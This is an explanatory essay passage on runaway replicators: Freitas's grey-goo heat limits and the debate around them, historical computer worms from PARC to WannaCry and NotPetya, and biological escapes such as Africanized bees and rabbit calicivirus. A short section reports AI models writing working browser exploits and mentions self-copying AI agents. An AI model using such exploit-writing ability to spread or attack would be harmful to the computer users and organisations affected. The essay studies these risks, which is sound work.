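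But another error cancels this one. Freitas says the last cycle consumes the remaining half of the biosphere, yet his value for E covers all of it. Releasing 5 × 10²³ joules at 10¹⁶ watts takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds, regardless of the number of cycles. So 20 months is about right for the whole heat-limited phase, if you accept his other assumptions. The seven-month figure for 300 K should be closer to four months.

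One of those assumptions, the amount of heat the goo would release, is harder to accept. Goo that lives on biomass can't release more energy than its food contains. Wood contains only about 19 MJ per kilogram, and Freitas estimated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat behind the 20-month figure. The goo could also use sunlight, but that wouldn't add heat, because the equation already counts all sunlight as heat. At 10¹⁶ watts, burning the entire biosphere would take about four months.

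The biosphere is also smaller than Freitas thought when he used an estimate of 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated about 550 billion tonnes, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. Half as much biomass means half as much heat, so the four months become two. The first calculation barely changes, because halving the biosphere removes only one of the 109 doublings. About 15% of the carbon is in microbes deep underground, where goo on the surface might not reach it.

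### Ways round the limit

The programmer Hal Finney disputed the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram within weeks, in a post to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology (Finney 2000, *Freitas on Gray Goo*). He pointed out that plants give off only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and found it odd to assume that advanced machines would do worse. At 10 MJ, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory, although Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

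Bradbury replied that efficient chemistry has to be slow. Cells mostly let molecules drift to where they are needed, which produces little heat but takes time. Goo that grew faster than living things would have to use energy to move its molecules. His argument is consistent with physics in general, since a process usually wastes the least energy when it runs slowly. But this doesn't establish how far below 100 MJ a fast machine could get, and the timetable depends on that number.

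Peter McCluskey made a more damaging objection on another mailing list, in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000). He pointed out that goo doesn't have to digest a forest to destroy it. It could turn a tenth of the living matter into copies of itself and cut up the rest to digest later. This would produce far less heat at first, so he thought the destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas had calculated. The goo might also carry heat from its advancing edge into areas it had already eaten.

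Freitas considered something similar, but only as an attack in which hostile machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start killing. Accidental goo could also kill more than it ate, just as bark beetles can kill a whole tree by feeding on a thin layer beneath its bark. The heat limit applies to how fast goo can copy itself, but people would care more about how fast it killed.

### What people would notice

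Even if 20 months were right, people would notice sooner, because they would see dead vegetation and hot ground long before the planet had warmed by 4°C. Finney mocked the idea that no one would notice until then by imagining people who lose New York and decide nothing is wrong because the global temperature has risen by less than four degrees. Bradbury agreed with him, and said the paper was only meant to set limits.

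An accident would probably begin at a single point, and Bradbury expected satellites to spot the heat there if they checked each place every few hours to every few days. Every few days looks too slow, because at a replication time of 100 seconds, one replicator would become a kilogram of goo in 68 minutes if it had enough food and stayed cool enough, and a steady wind of 10 metres a second could carry some of it 860 km in a day. Bradbury also wanted a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to sample air and water, since goo that ate living matter would probably release gases such as nitrogen oxides.

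More sensitive instruments add little warning time when the threat grows exponentially. Freitas's most alarming example was "gray dust", hypothetical machines that float in the air, build themselves almost entirely from its gases and run on sunlight. He thought they would be very difficult to make. If they could copy themselves every 2,750 seconds, they would go from dimming the sun by 1% to filling the sky in 2,750 × ln(100) seconds, or about three and a half hours. A detector a million times more sensitive would extend the warning to only 14 hours.

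Darkening the whole sky from one release site would take weeks, because the wind would have to carry the dust around the world. Finney was struck that a single one of these machines could do it in two days, but that calculation leaves out distance.

A slow goo might produce too little heat for satellites to detect, but it would have to consume living things faster than they grow back. Freitas estimated that the biosphere can replace between 0.4% and 10% of its mass each year. Goo that consumed no more than that would need between 10 and 250 years to consume the whole biosphere even if nothing grew back, and people could find it by examining samples of soil and water.

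Grey goo could also multiply where few people look. Freitas imagined one version growing on methane and carbon dioxide in the deep sea before coming ashore. He calculated that it would noticeably warm the water near the seabed when there were only about 20,000 tonnes of it worldwide, less than a billionth of the carbon available to it. Detecting that warming would require thermometers near the seabed.

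Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a much simpler replicator, one that ate only asphalt or tyre rubber. Its food would be uniform and rich in energy, and vehicles would carry it along the roads. The heat limit would do little to slow it, because the world's road asphalt weighs, by his estimate, only about 0.6% as much as the biosphere. Even at 100 MJ per kilogram and 4°C of warming, the goo could eat all the asphalt in three or four days, which would be a disaster for transport but would not destroy the biosphere.

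### Many seeds at once

Goo would be hardest to stop if it began growing in many places at the same time. A day after his first post, Finney imagined someone releasing rock-coated nanomachines as dust over many months, until billions or trillions of them had settled. They would then all start to multiply together, with no single hot spot large enough to attract attention. He calculated that the goo would go from warming the Earth by four degrees to boiling its water in six or seven doublings, which is a matter of minutes. (Freitas's equation gives closer to five.)

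The goo's heat output could rise that quickly, but the Earth's temperature could not. The equation gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. By Freitas's figures, warming the atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules, which would take nearly four hours even at the heat output that would eventually boil water. The whole biosphere contains only enough energy to warm the air by about 20 degrees, so Finney's goo would run out of food long before it boiled the sea. The plants it touched would still burn, though, and the average temperature would rise too late to serve as a warning.

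Bradbury replied that Finney was describing an intentionally designed terrorist weapon. He also doubted that the goo could grow evenly, because deserts, ice and oceans contain too little for it to eat. The richer areas would show up as hot spots, and defenders could base themselves in the barren ones. According to a further reply in the thread (2000), there could still be hundreds of billions of seeds in places where they could grow, and defenders might be able to destroy a few hundred hot spots but not billions.

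Bradbury's point about weapons matters most for accidents. A replicator that escapes from a laboratory starts in one place, so people have time to respond during the weeks it needs to travel. In Finney's scenario, there is no such delay only because someone spreads the seeds first.

But people might also spread replicators widely for a useful purpose, as with the oil-eating machines or self-multiplying sensors discussed earlier. If those failed to stop, the accident would begin everywhere they had been spread at once. Joy told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000) that he was less worried about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result.

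### A defence made of nanomachines

It is physically hard for goo to spread quickly without giving off a lot of heat, but that heat is a useful warning only if someone is watching for it, recognises what it means and has a way to stop the goo. Freitas recommended continuous infrared monitoring by satellite, research into countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He also proposed eventually making large numbers of policing nanomachines, preferably ones that could not copy themselves, and deploying them before any outbreak.

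He thought these machines would have the advantage over growing goo. They could be ready in overwhelming numbers and would not have to spend energy on copying themselves, and it is easier to break a complicated machine than to build one. If a defender needs a time d to find and destroy a replicator of its own size, the defenders can stop the goo from growing when

mass of defenders ≥ (d/τ) × mass of goo.

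For example, if d is ten seconds and τ is 100 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the goo's mass. But by the time the goo reached the heat limit at 300 K, this would require five million tonnes of defenders, all in the right places.

Freitas also worked out what it would take to catch goo much earlier. About 10²¹ machines could inspect every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, for 100 seconds once a year. They would take up about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the power that people generated at the time. He proposed catching gray dust with a net around the whole planet, with holes less than half a micron wide. Defenders launched from a million sites would pull the net down through the atmosphere in a day, and special procedures would deal with insects and birds that had breathed in the dust.

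Finney thought the paper's goo and defenders were badly mismatched. The defenders would be among the most sophisticated nanomachines imaginable, while the goo couldn't match the efficiency of a green plant. He expected goo to arrive long before anyone could build such defenders. Bradbury answered that a defence could start with existing heat sensors and much cruder weapons. Diamond burns in air at around 600 to 800°C, so a propane torch could destroy goo made of it. For larger outbreaks he suggested neutron beams and, as a last resort, nuclear bombs.

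Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney. He argued that military replicators would not stay in place to be captured, and noted that people can't reliably protect their own computers, even though they can inspect every byte of memory. This objection is strong if someone designs the goo to evade the defence, but weaker for an accident, where nobody is trying to help the goo escape. McCluskey gave examples that also apply to accidents, pointing out that people often detect epidemics and wildfires early and still suffer great damage.

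Joy thought the defence itself would be dangerous. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected in his Wired essay that nothing could stop such a shield from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. Freitas's paper did not change his mind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him later that year calling such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." He told Walker that a defence would also have to be perfect, since it would have to stop every threat, including unknown ones.

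Freitas preferred defenders that can't copy themselves, which partly addresses this danger because a faulty batch could not multiply. But 10²¹ machines that enter living cells and destroy whatever they identify as intruders could do terrible harm if they made a mistake. Freitas and Merkle replied that giving up the research would be worse. They expected any ban to fail and to hold back responsible groups most, leaving people with no defence when somebody else built the goo. Their argument is stronger for deliberate attacks than for accidents, because even a partial ban would leave fewer people building replicators that could escape.

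Bradbury thought preparation mattered more than whether the goo took 7 months or 20. If people had already stockpiled weapons against it, they could deploy the weapons in days or weeks. If they had not taken the threat seriously, even 20 months might not be enough. He compared being unprepared to knowing how to make antibiotics but keeping none in stock because outbreaks are rare.

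## Computer worms that spread beyond their makers' control

Nobody has tested Bradbury's advice on grey goo, because nobody has built any. People have much more experience with computer worms. The fastest worms have doubled in number within seconds, and researchers have measured some outbreaks almost minute by minute.

The makers of two early worms accidentally lost control of them. Most large worms since then were released deliberately, but some spread further than their makers seem to have wanted, and luck limited the harm others did.

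### An overnight test at Xerox

The people who first called a program a worm wanted it to be useful. Around 1980, John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how they used the idle machines to run a worm made of several segments, each on a different computer. The segments exchanged messages, and if one stopped responding, the others found an idle computer and loaded a new copy of the program onto it.

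One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test this mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and crashed it. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that each new segment crashed as soon as it started. The segments that still worked kept looking for a machine that could run a new segment, and crashed every machine they tried.

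The PARC worm ran out of control probably because its new copies were broken, since it was programmed to replace any segment that failed. A copying error that breaks a nanomachine, by contrast, should stop it from spreading. Shoch and Hupp also found that a worm could grow without any corrupted copy. If a fault split the network between the two segments of a worm, each would register the other as failed and start a replacement. When the connection came back, there would be two worms.

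Shoch and Hupp couldn't stop the worm by hand, because the building was large and some of the computers were in locked rooms. But they had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a message over the network that made every running segment quit, and the worm stopped at once, leaving 100 dead machines. Nobody lost any data, because they had left out the code a worm needs to write to a disk. Afterwards they added a "worm watcher", a program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set size. Their later worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

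This case supports the care and response premises about as strongly as any case could. The designers built in limits before they clearly understood the danger, and the limits worked. But they also had free access to the whole network, and every working copy still responded to the command to stop.

### One time in seven

Robert Tappan Morris had no such command ready when he released a worm on 2 November 1988. He was a first-year graduate student at Cornell who wanted to show how poor computer network security was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention or interfering with anyone's work. The worm multiplied in a way he had not intended.

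For this to work, copies had to be kept from piling up on the same computer, so Morris made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, leave it alone. But he realised that programmers could protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he set the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected copies to disappear whenever people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

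A rough calculation shows why this failed. Suppose every vulnerable computer already has the worm, and each copy tries r of these computers a day. One try in seven succeeds, so each copy makes r/7 new copies a day. If people shut each computer down once a week, a seventh of the copies disappear each day. The number of copies then stays level only if

r/7 = 1/7, so r = 1.

The shutdowns could therefore keep up only if each copy tried no more than one computer a day. If each copy tried seven an hour, the number of copies would double every hour. Even after every vulnerable computer had the worm, each would go on collecting copies until it crashed. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now*, said Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

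The worm reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the Internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how quickly people reacted. The outbreak began some time after 5 p.m. on the US east coast. By early morning, programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had captured copies and begun to take them apart, and at 5 a.m. the Berkeley group had an initial set of steps to halt the spread. By about 9 that evening, programmers at Purdue had found a simpler method.

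Distributing these instructions was harder, because they had to travel over the same network as the worm. Many sites had disconnected themselves for protection, so they missed the advice. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late. The outbreak disrupted the Internet for days, and dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

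Morris had thought about how to limit the worm as carefully as many designers would. But he weakened his own safeguard so that the worm could survive attempts to remove it, and he misjudged how far he could weaken it. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the losses. The court held that the government only had to prove he meant to break into the computers.

### Slammer and the logistic model

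Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, left people only minutes to act, compared with hours in 1988. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The whole program was 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph.

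Slammer spread by sending copies of itself to random Internet addresses. The usual description of this kind of spread is the logistic model, in which growth depends on how many machines already have the worm and on what share of the vulnerable machines do not:

dI/dt = K × I × (1 − I/N).

I is the number of infected machines, N is the number that were vulnerable at the start, and K is the growth rate when the outbreak begins. The part in brackets is the share still uninfected. It is close to 1 at first, so the worm doubles every ln(2)/K seconds. As the share shrinks, more and more copies arrive at machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. If the outbreak starts from one machine, then after t seconds

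I = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−Kt)).

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team gave Slammer's early doubling time as 8.5 seconds, which makes K about 0.082 per second. With N at 75,000, 133 machines in the model are infected after one minute and about 14,000 after two. Half are infected after 2 minutes 18 seconds, and 90% are infected 27 seconds later. Code Red, a 2001 worm that took 37 minutes to double, would have needed more than 11 hours to spread from one machine to half of the 359,000 machines it infected.

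The doubling time follows from how fast the worm sent out copies. If each infected machine tries s random addresses a second out of A possible ones, then K = sN/A. Moore and colleagues estimated that early in the outbreak each machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and the Internet had about 4.3 billion. That gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. The small gap would be expected if there were more vulnerable machines than the team could count, and they thought there certainly were.

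Slammer took longer to finish than the model predicts because its own traffic congested the networks. After about three minutes, the worldwide total levelled off at a little over 55 million tries a second, because many networks had no capacity left and some had failed altogether. The total would have been 300 million if 75,000 machines had kept up their early pace. But 55 million random tries a second still cut the number of untouched machines by a factor of ten every three minutes, so the congestion saved very few of them.

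Within an hour, people at many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy because few essential services used the same channel. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, since the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters went up. They concluded that only automatic defences could act in time. Three of the team had already warned, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), that attackers could rapidly gain control of vast numbers of machines.

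Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic led to cancelled flights, broken cash machines and trouble at an emergency call centre. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. Nobody had identified the author when the team published, so it isn't clear how much of this the author intended. The part of the code that chose addresses had two mistakes, so each copy could reach only some of the Internet, though together the copies reached nearly all of it.

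### A kill switch and a border

Two worms destroyed data in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, traces both to a leak from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that could take over a Windows computer without its user doing anything. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many people hadn't installed it.

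WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea, and it infected about 230,000 computers in some seven hours. Then the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm looked up a web address made of gibberish. He registered the address for a small fee, and newly infected computers that could reach it stopped encrypting files. (Some network operators may have blocked the address, which would have left their own computers at greater risk.)

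Nobody outside the attackers' group knows why the worm had this kill switch. Hutchins has suggested, based on flaws in the code, that WannaCry got out before its makers had finished it. If he is right, the attack was partly an accident, and the kill switch may have been left over from testing.

NotPetya, which followed on 27 June, was a Russian attack on Ukraine. It entered through accounting software used by 80% of Ukrainian firms, then spread only inside the networks it had reached, not across the open Internet as WannaCry did. The attackers apparently meant this to keep the damage within Ukraine, but company networks cross borders. The Danish shipping firm Maersk had the software on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm went on to wipe almost all of the company's data. One backup of a vital server survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline. NotPetya also hit many companies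 in Russia.

About a quarter of NotPetya's infections were outside Ukraine, and they probably accounted for much of the cost. A deliberate attack can therefore also cause extensive accidental damage. Like Morris, the attackers chose a limit for their worm but overestimated how well it would work.

### Why outbreaks end

None of these worms infected every computer, mainly because a worm can only enter machines that share a particular flaw. Morris's worm could infect just two kinds of computer running related versions of one operating system. EternalBlue worked on about 400 million Windows machines before the patch, out of perhaps two billion computers in the world. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users whose computers WannaCry had infected. Grey goo would be less limited because it could consume many kinds of material.

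Patching further reduces the number of vulnerable machines, N, which also slows the worm by lowering its growth rate, K = sN/A. If people had patched 90% of the machines that Slammer infected, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 85, and it would have taken about 23 minutes to reach 90% of the remaining 7,500. The patch would have prevented 90% of the infections but given administrators only about 20 extra minutes. A patch for Slammer's flaw did exist, and a researcher had discovered the flaw six months before the outbreak.

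Big worms have also become rarer. Halstead and Righetti reviewed 17 major worms from between 1999 and 2017, and 13 of them came out before 2005. Individuals with modest skills made many of those 13. ILOVEYOU, which infected around 50 million computers in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks to make. Microsoft then began filtering email. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it changed the default settings in Windows XP, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%.

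The list comes from publicly reported damage figures that Halstead and Righetti do not trust. Still, the worms on it did infect many machines, and the decline fits what is known about security. People were bad at stopping individual outbreaks, but they learned from them and made later ones harder to start.

### What a worse worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti asked whether AI could reverse that trend by helping more people write powerful exploits. They first estimated what the 2017 worms had cost. They put NotPetya at about $10 billion, based mostly on a study that counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight large firms and $7.3 billion among their customers further down the supply chain. They put WannaCry at about $1 billion by scaling up from losses at hospitals in England, but had little confidence in that figure. Even so, these may be the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

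They then asked what would have happened if WannaCry had had no kill switch and no patch had existed. The worm was doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would have infected all 400 million vulnerable computers within another 13 hours, at a cost of nearly $4 trillion if damage rose in step with infections. But under the logistic model, in which growth slows as fewer uninfected computers remain, the worm would have reached only about half of them by then. Defenders would also have used the time to disconnect machines. And damage wouldn't have risen in step with infections, because a company that has to close when a tenth of its computers fail doesn't lose ten times as much when the rest fail too.

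Other methods gave lower figures. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's national income, and the same share of the world economy would be $408 billion. An official claimed that the worm destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers, and the same share worldwide would be 100 million computers. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing these at $25 billion, although at their assumed price of $500 each it would be $50 billion. In 2019, the insurer Lloyd's estimated that similar hypothetical attacks would cause losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Based on all these estimates, Halstead and Righetti judged that the worst versions of the 2017 worms would have done damage on the order of $100 billion.

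That would be a disaster, but it is about 0.1% of annual world economic output. The study did not estimate deaths or political effects.

They argue that such attacks are rare because few people can write what they call an "elite exploit", which needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker nearly complete control of the machine, and works on more than 10 million systems. The other steps in an attack are much easier. The Shadow Brokers' leak was a kind of natural experiment, since two states each launched their first worm on this scale within about ten weeks of getting such exploits for free.

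To check their reasoning, they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters replied in the summer of 2025, and 4 experts and 13 superforecasters replied in a second wave that winter. Everyone received a shortened draft of the study without its authors' estimates. For the central question, respondents imagined that anyone could download an AI model without safeguards, and that it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months.

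| First-wave median answers for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI makes elite exploits widely available | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI makes elite exploits widely available | $67 billion | $33 billion |

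The increases are more informative than the totals. Worms of this kind caused roughly $1 billion of damage a year on average between 2009 and 2025. By that standard, the respondents' starting figures were at least ten times too high, and Halstead and Righetti found them implausible. With only a handful of experts, one unusual answer could also shift the median a long way. But both groups agreed that losing this bottleneck would multiply the risk several times. Some respondents added that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they would aim their attacks badly.

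Most respondents expected AI to reach this level around 2030 or a little later, which already looks too slow. Early in 2026, one of Anthropic's AI models wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which the company previewed that April, did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti did not think anyone had yet met their condition, because Anthropic had not released Mythos without safeguards. Their estimates exclude worms that can rewrite themselves after release, so they do not cover AI agents that copy themselves.

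### Trusted updates and emergency patches

A worm doesn't need a rare exploit if people install it themselves. Programmers build much of their software from ready-made packages, which they download from public registries. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for the programming language JavaScript. It stole programmers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their packages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that more than 500 packages had been compromised. A second version of the worm appeared that November.

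Varied hardware offers little protection here because the same package can run on many kinds of machine. But a registry also lets defenders act in one place. GitHub, which owns npm, could remove the infected packages for everyone at once, which nobody could do for Slammer.

Flaws are harder to deal with in software that people run on millions of separate machines. One example is PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using AI models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before website owners could update. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily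 limited access to their own sites.

Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is encouraging, since a worm like Slammer could have infected the unpatched sites in minutes. But the lack of mass attacks may have as much to do with the attackers as with the patching, because nobody is known to have released a worm.

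Patching has become faster. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days to install a typical fix. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners had patched more than 92% of them within 23 days. But AI may speed up attackers more. Halstead and Righetti expect it to help people find flaws, write exploits and write patches, but to do much less to get patches installed. They therefore think the risk will rise for two weeks to three months after a more capable model comes out, and are unsure about the longer term.

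### Origin and response for ordinary software

Somebody wrote every worm in this history, so the origin premise is literally true of them all. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, but that many bytes can be arranged in about 10⁹⁰⁵ different ways. More than one of those arrangements would work as a worm, but ordinary software has no realistic chance of turning into one through random errors. The nearest thing to an exception is the PARC worm, which probably spread out of control because of a copying error, but it could already copy itself before the error.

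The fact that no replicator will appear by chance is much less reassuring for software than for nanomachines, because thousands of people are able to write a self-replicating program. A single student wrote the Morris worm within about a month, whereas building a self-replicating nanomachine would take a long and difficult project, if anyone can do it at all.

The premise that people would notice an outbreak and stop it has weaker support. At PARC, people stopped the worm with a command they had prepared. In 1988, people found a remedy within a day but struggled to deliver it. Almost nothing people did against Slammer worked in time. WannaCry slowed down because its makers had left a kill switch in it that one person happened to find.

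The damage has stayed limited mostly because of work people did before the outbreak, such as patching, filtering and replacing old systems, and because no single flaw is present in every computer. Luck also helped, since worms were not always written to do as much harm as they could have. Slammer's author could have added a few lines of code to erase tens of thousands of servers, and no administrator would have had time to prevent it.

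## Living replicators, from invasive species to mirror bacteria

Unlike computer worms, which can spread only through machines that people have built and connected, living things can spread without human help. They are also the only replicators known to have transformed a planet.

Cyanobacteria changed the Earth more than any other organisms. These microbes use sunlight to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide, and they give off oxygen as waste. The early Earth's air contained almost no oxygen. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, and cyanobacteria may have evolved several hundred million years earlier. Many other microbes alive at the time could not tolerate oxygen, and their descendants survive mostly where it doesn't reach, such as in mud and animal guts.

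Cyanobacteria multiply quickly, but they changed the atmosphere extremely slowly. The most common kind in today's ocean has a population of about 3 × 10²⁷ cells and divides roughly once a day. A single cell could reach that number in 91 doublings, or about three months, if nothing slowed it down. Yet oxygen did not approach its present level until about 400 million years ago, some two billion years after it first built up. Iron in the sea and volcanic gases kept reacting with the oxygen, and a shortage of nutrients limited the growth of cyanobacteria.

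So a replicator with no intelligence or purpose can transform a planet. Nobody designed cyanobacteria, so the origin premise, taken literally, is false for living things. But such an event is rare and slow. Biologists think that oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved only once, and other organisms had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to the oxygen, which animals now depend on.

### Rabbits, bees and a rabbit virus

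People can move an organism to a new continent in weeks, leaving its predators and diseases behind. Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in 1859 so that hunters could shoot them. They had few natural enemies there, and a female could produce five or more young seven times a year. By 1995 there were about 300 million rabbits, according to *Rabbit calicivirus*, a history by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Austin released his rabbits deliberately, but in two other cases people were trying to contain the organism.

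In 1956, the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African honeybee queens to Brazil. European honeybees did poorly in the tropics, and Kerr hoped to breed a bee that would do better there. He kept the colonies near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo, behind grilles that let worker bees through but not the larger queens. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the grilles, and 26 colonies escaped with their queens.

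Their descendants interbred with European bees and became known as Africanized bees. They reached Texas in 1990, about 7,700 km away in a straight line, after advancing an average of more than 230 km a year. In the late 1980s, the American and Mexican governments had tried to hold them back with traps in southern Mexico, but the swarms got through. The bees defend their nests in large numbers and have killed hundreds of people.

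Cold weather has kept African bees from spreading far beyond central Argentina or the southern United States. They put more of their food into producing new swarms and less into stored honey than European bees do, so they spread fast where flowers bloom all year but starve in a long winter. Nobody has got rid of them within their range, and Brazilian beekeepers have learned to work with them.

The second organism was the rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which CSIRO wanted to use against Austin's rabbits. The disease had kept rabbit numbers down in Europe. A German institute refused to supply the virus because its scientists weren't sure it was safe for Australia's native animals. The Australians got it elsewhere, tested it in a secure laboratory, and in March 1995 moved the work to pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia. CSIRO planned to release the virus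 in 1998.

Rabbit calicivirus escaped from Wardang Island after six months. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. A few days later, warm weather brought out more insects, which probably helped the virus spread to other rabbits inside the quarantine area. A light wind was blowing from the west, towards the mainland.

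By October the virus was on the mainland, and in November it killed 95% of the rabbits at one study site in the Flinders Ranges. More than 30 million may have died in the surrounding areas. In *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations*, Story, Berman and colleagues (2004) found that the virus was in Queensland by December and crossed that state at no less than 91 km a month. Its early effects there varied so much that one of their counts showed rabbit density rising by 81%.

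A virus like this runs short of victims. The number of rabbits that each sick rabbit goes on to infect is roughly

R = R₀ × S,

where R₀ is the number it would infect at the start of the outbreak and S is the share of the original population that is still alive and susceptible. The outbreak shrinks once R falls below 1. If each sick rabbit infects ten others at first, then after 95% have died it infects only half a rabbit on average, and the chain of infection soon breaks.

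Immunity helped the rabbits too. Most of the survivors with antibodies at the Flinders Ranges site had been three to seven weeks old when they caught the virus. PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia* reports that the disease killed up to 98% of rabbits in dry areas, but a harmless related virus partly protected some rabbits, and resistance began to develop in the 2000s. CSIRO's *A growing problem* reports that the virus kept rabbit numbers low for over a decade before they began to rise again. A second strain, which CSIRO identified in 2015, then spread across the whole continent within 18 months.

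Neither organism came close to overrunning the world, but both escaped despite barriers built to contain them. A visitor removed one barrier without knowing what it was for, and insects probably carried the virus past the other. Both cases count against relying on built-in limits, which are part of the care premise. The rabbit virus is a poorer test of the response premise, because many Australians were glad to see it spread. The government officially released it in 1996, two years ahead of schedule.

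### The bacterium that was supposed to kill every plant

A more alarming story concerns *Klebsiella planticola*, a soil bacterium that researchers engineered in the late 1980s to turn crop waste into alcohol. The engineered strain was never released. If it had been, farmers could have spread the leftover sludge, with the living bacteria in it, on their fields as fertiliser.

In *Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth* (1999), Holmes, Ingham and colleagues added the engineered strain to small containers of sandy soil planted with wheat. The wheat died, but it survived when they added the parent strain, which lacked the extra gene for making alcohol. They concluded that the engineered strain could last long enough in some soils to affect other soil life, and called for more research on whether this would happen outdoors.

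Elaine Ingham, a soil ecologist who had supervised the work at Oregon State University, made much stronger claims to New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification. She said that US regulators had approved the bacterium for field tests, and that a single release could have spread it around the world and into the roots of every land plant, where it would have made enough alcohol to kill them all (Ingham, 2001, *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary) before the (New Zealand) Royal Commission*). The NZ Herald ran the story as *GM bug 'could end all life'*, and campaigners were still repeating it many years later.

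The scientists Walter, Berridge and Tribe checked the claim in *Evidence in Rebuttal* and found that the paper Ingham had cited did not exist. She then pointed them to the 1999 experiment, which had used one variety of wheat in one kind of poor soil. They also found no record that US regulators had approved a field trial. The bacteria in the experiment had produced about 20 micrograms of alcohol per millilitre, but it takes about 10 milligrams per millilitre, 500 times as much, to affect plant growth. Natural strains of the same species also make alcohol, and no one had seen them harm plants.

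The most important finding for a runaway accident was that the bacteria were dying out. If b is the rate at which cells divide and d is the rate at which they die, a population of N cells changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d) × N.

A replicator can spread only where b is larger than d. In the containers, the number of engineered bacteria fell about a million-fold in eight weeks, halving roughly every three days, so they were not going to spread to every root on Earth. The engineers had started from a mutant that couldn't make a substance it needed for growth, and the added gene was a further burden.

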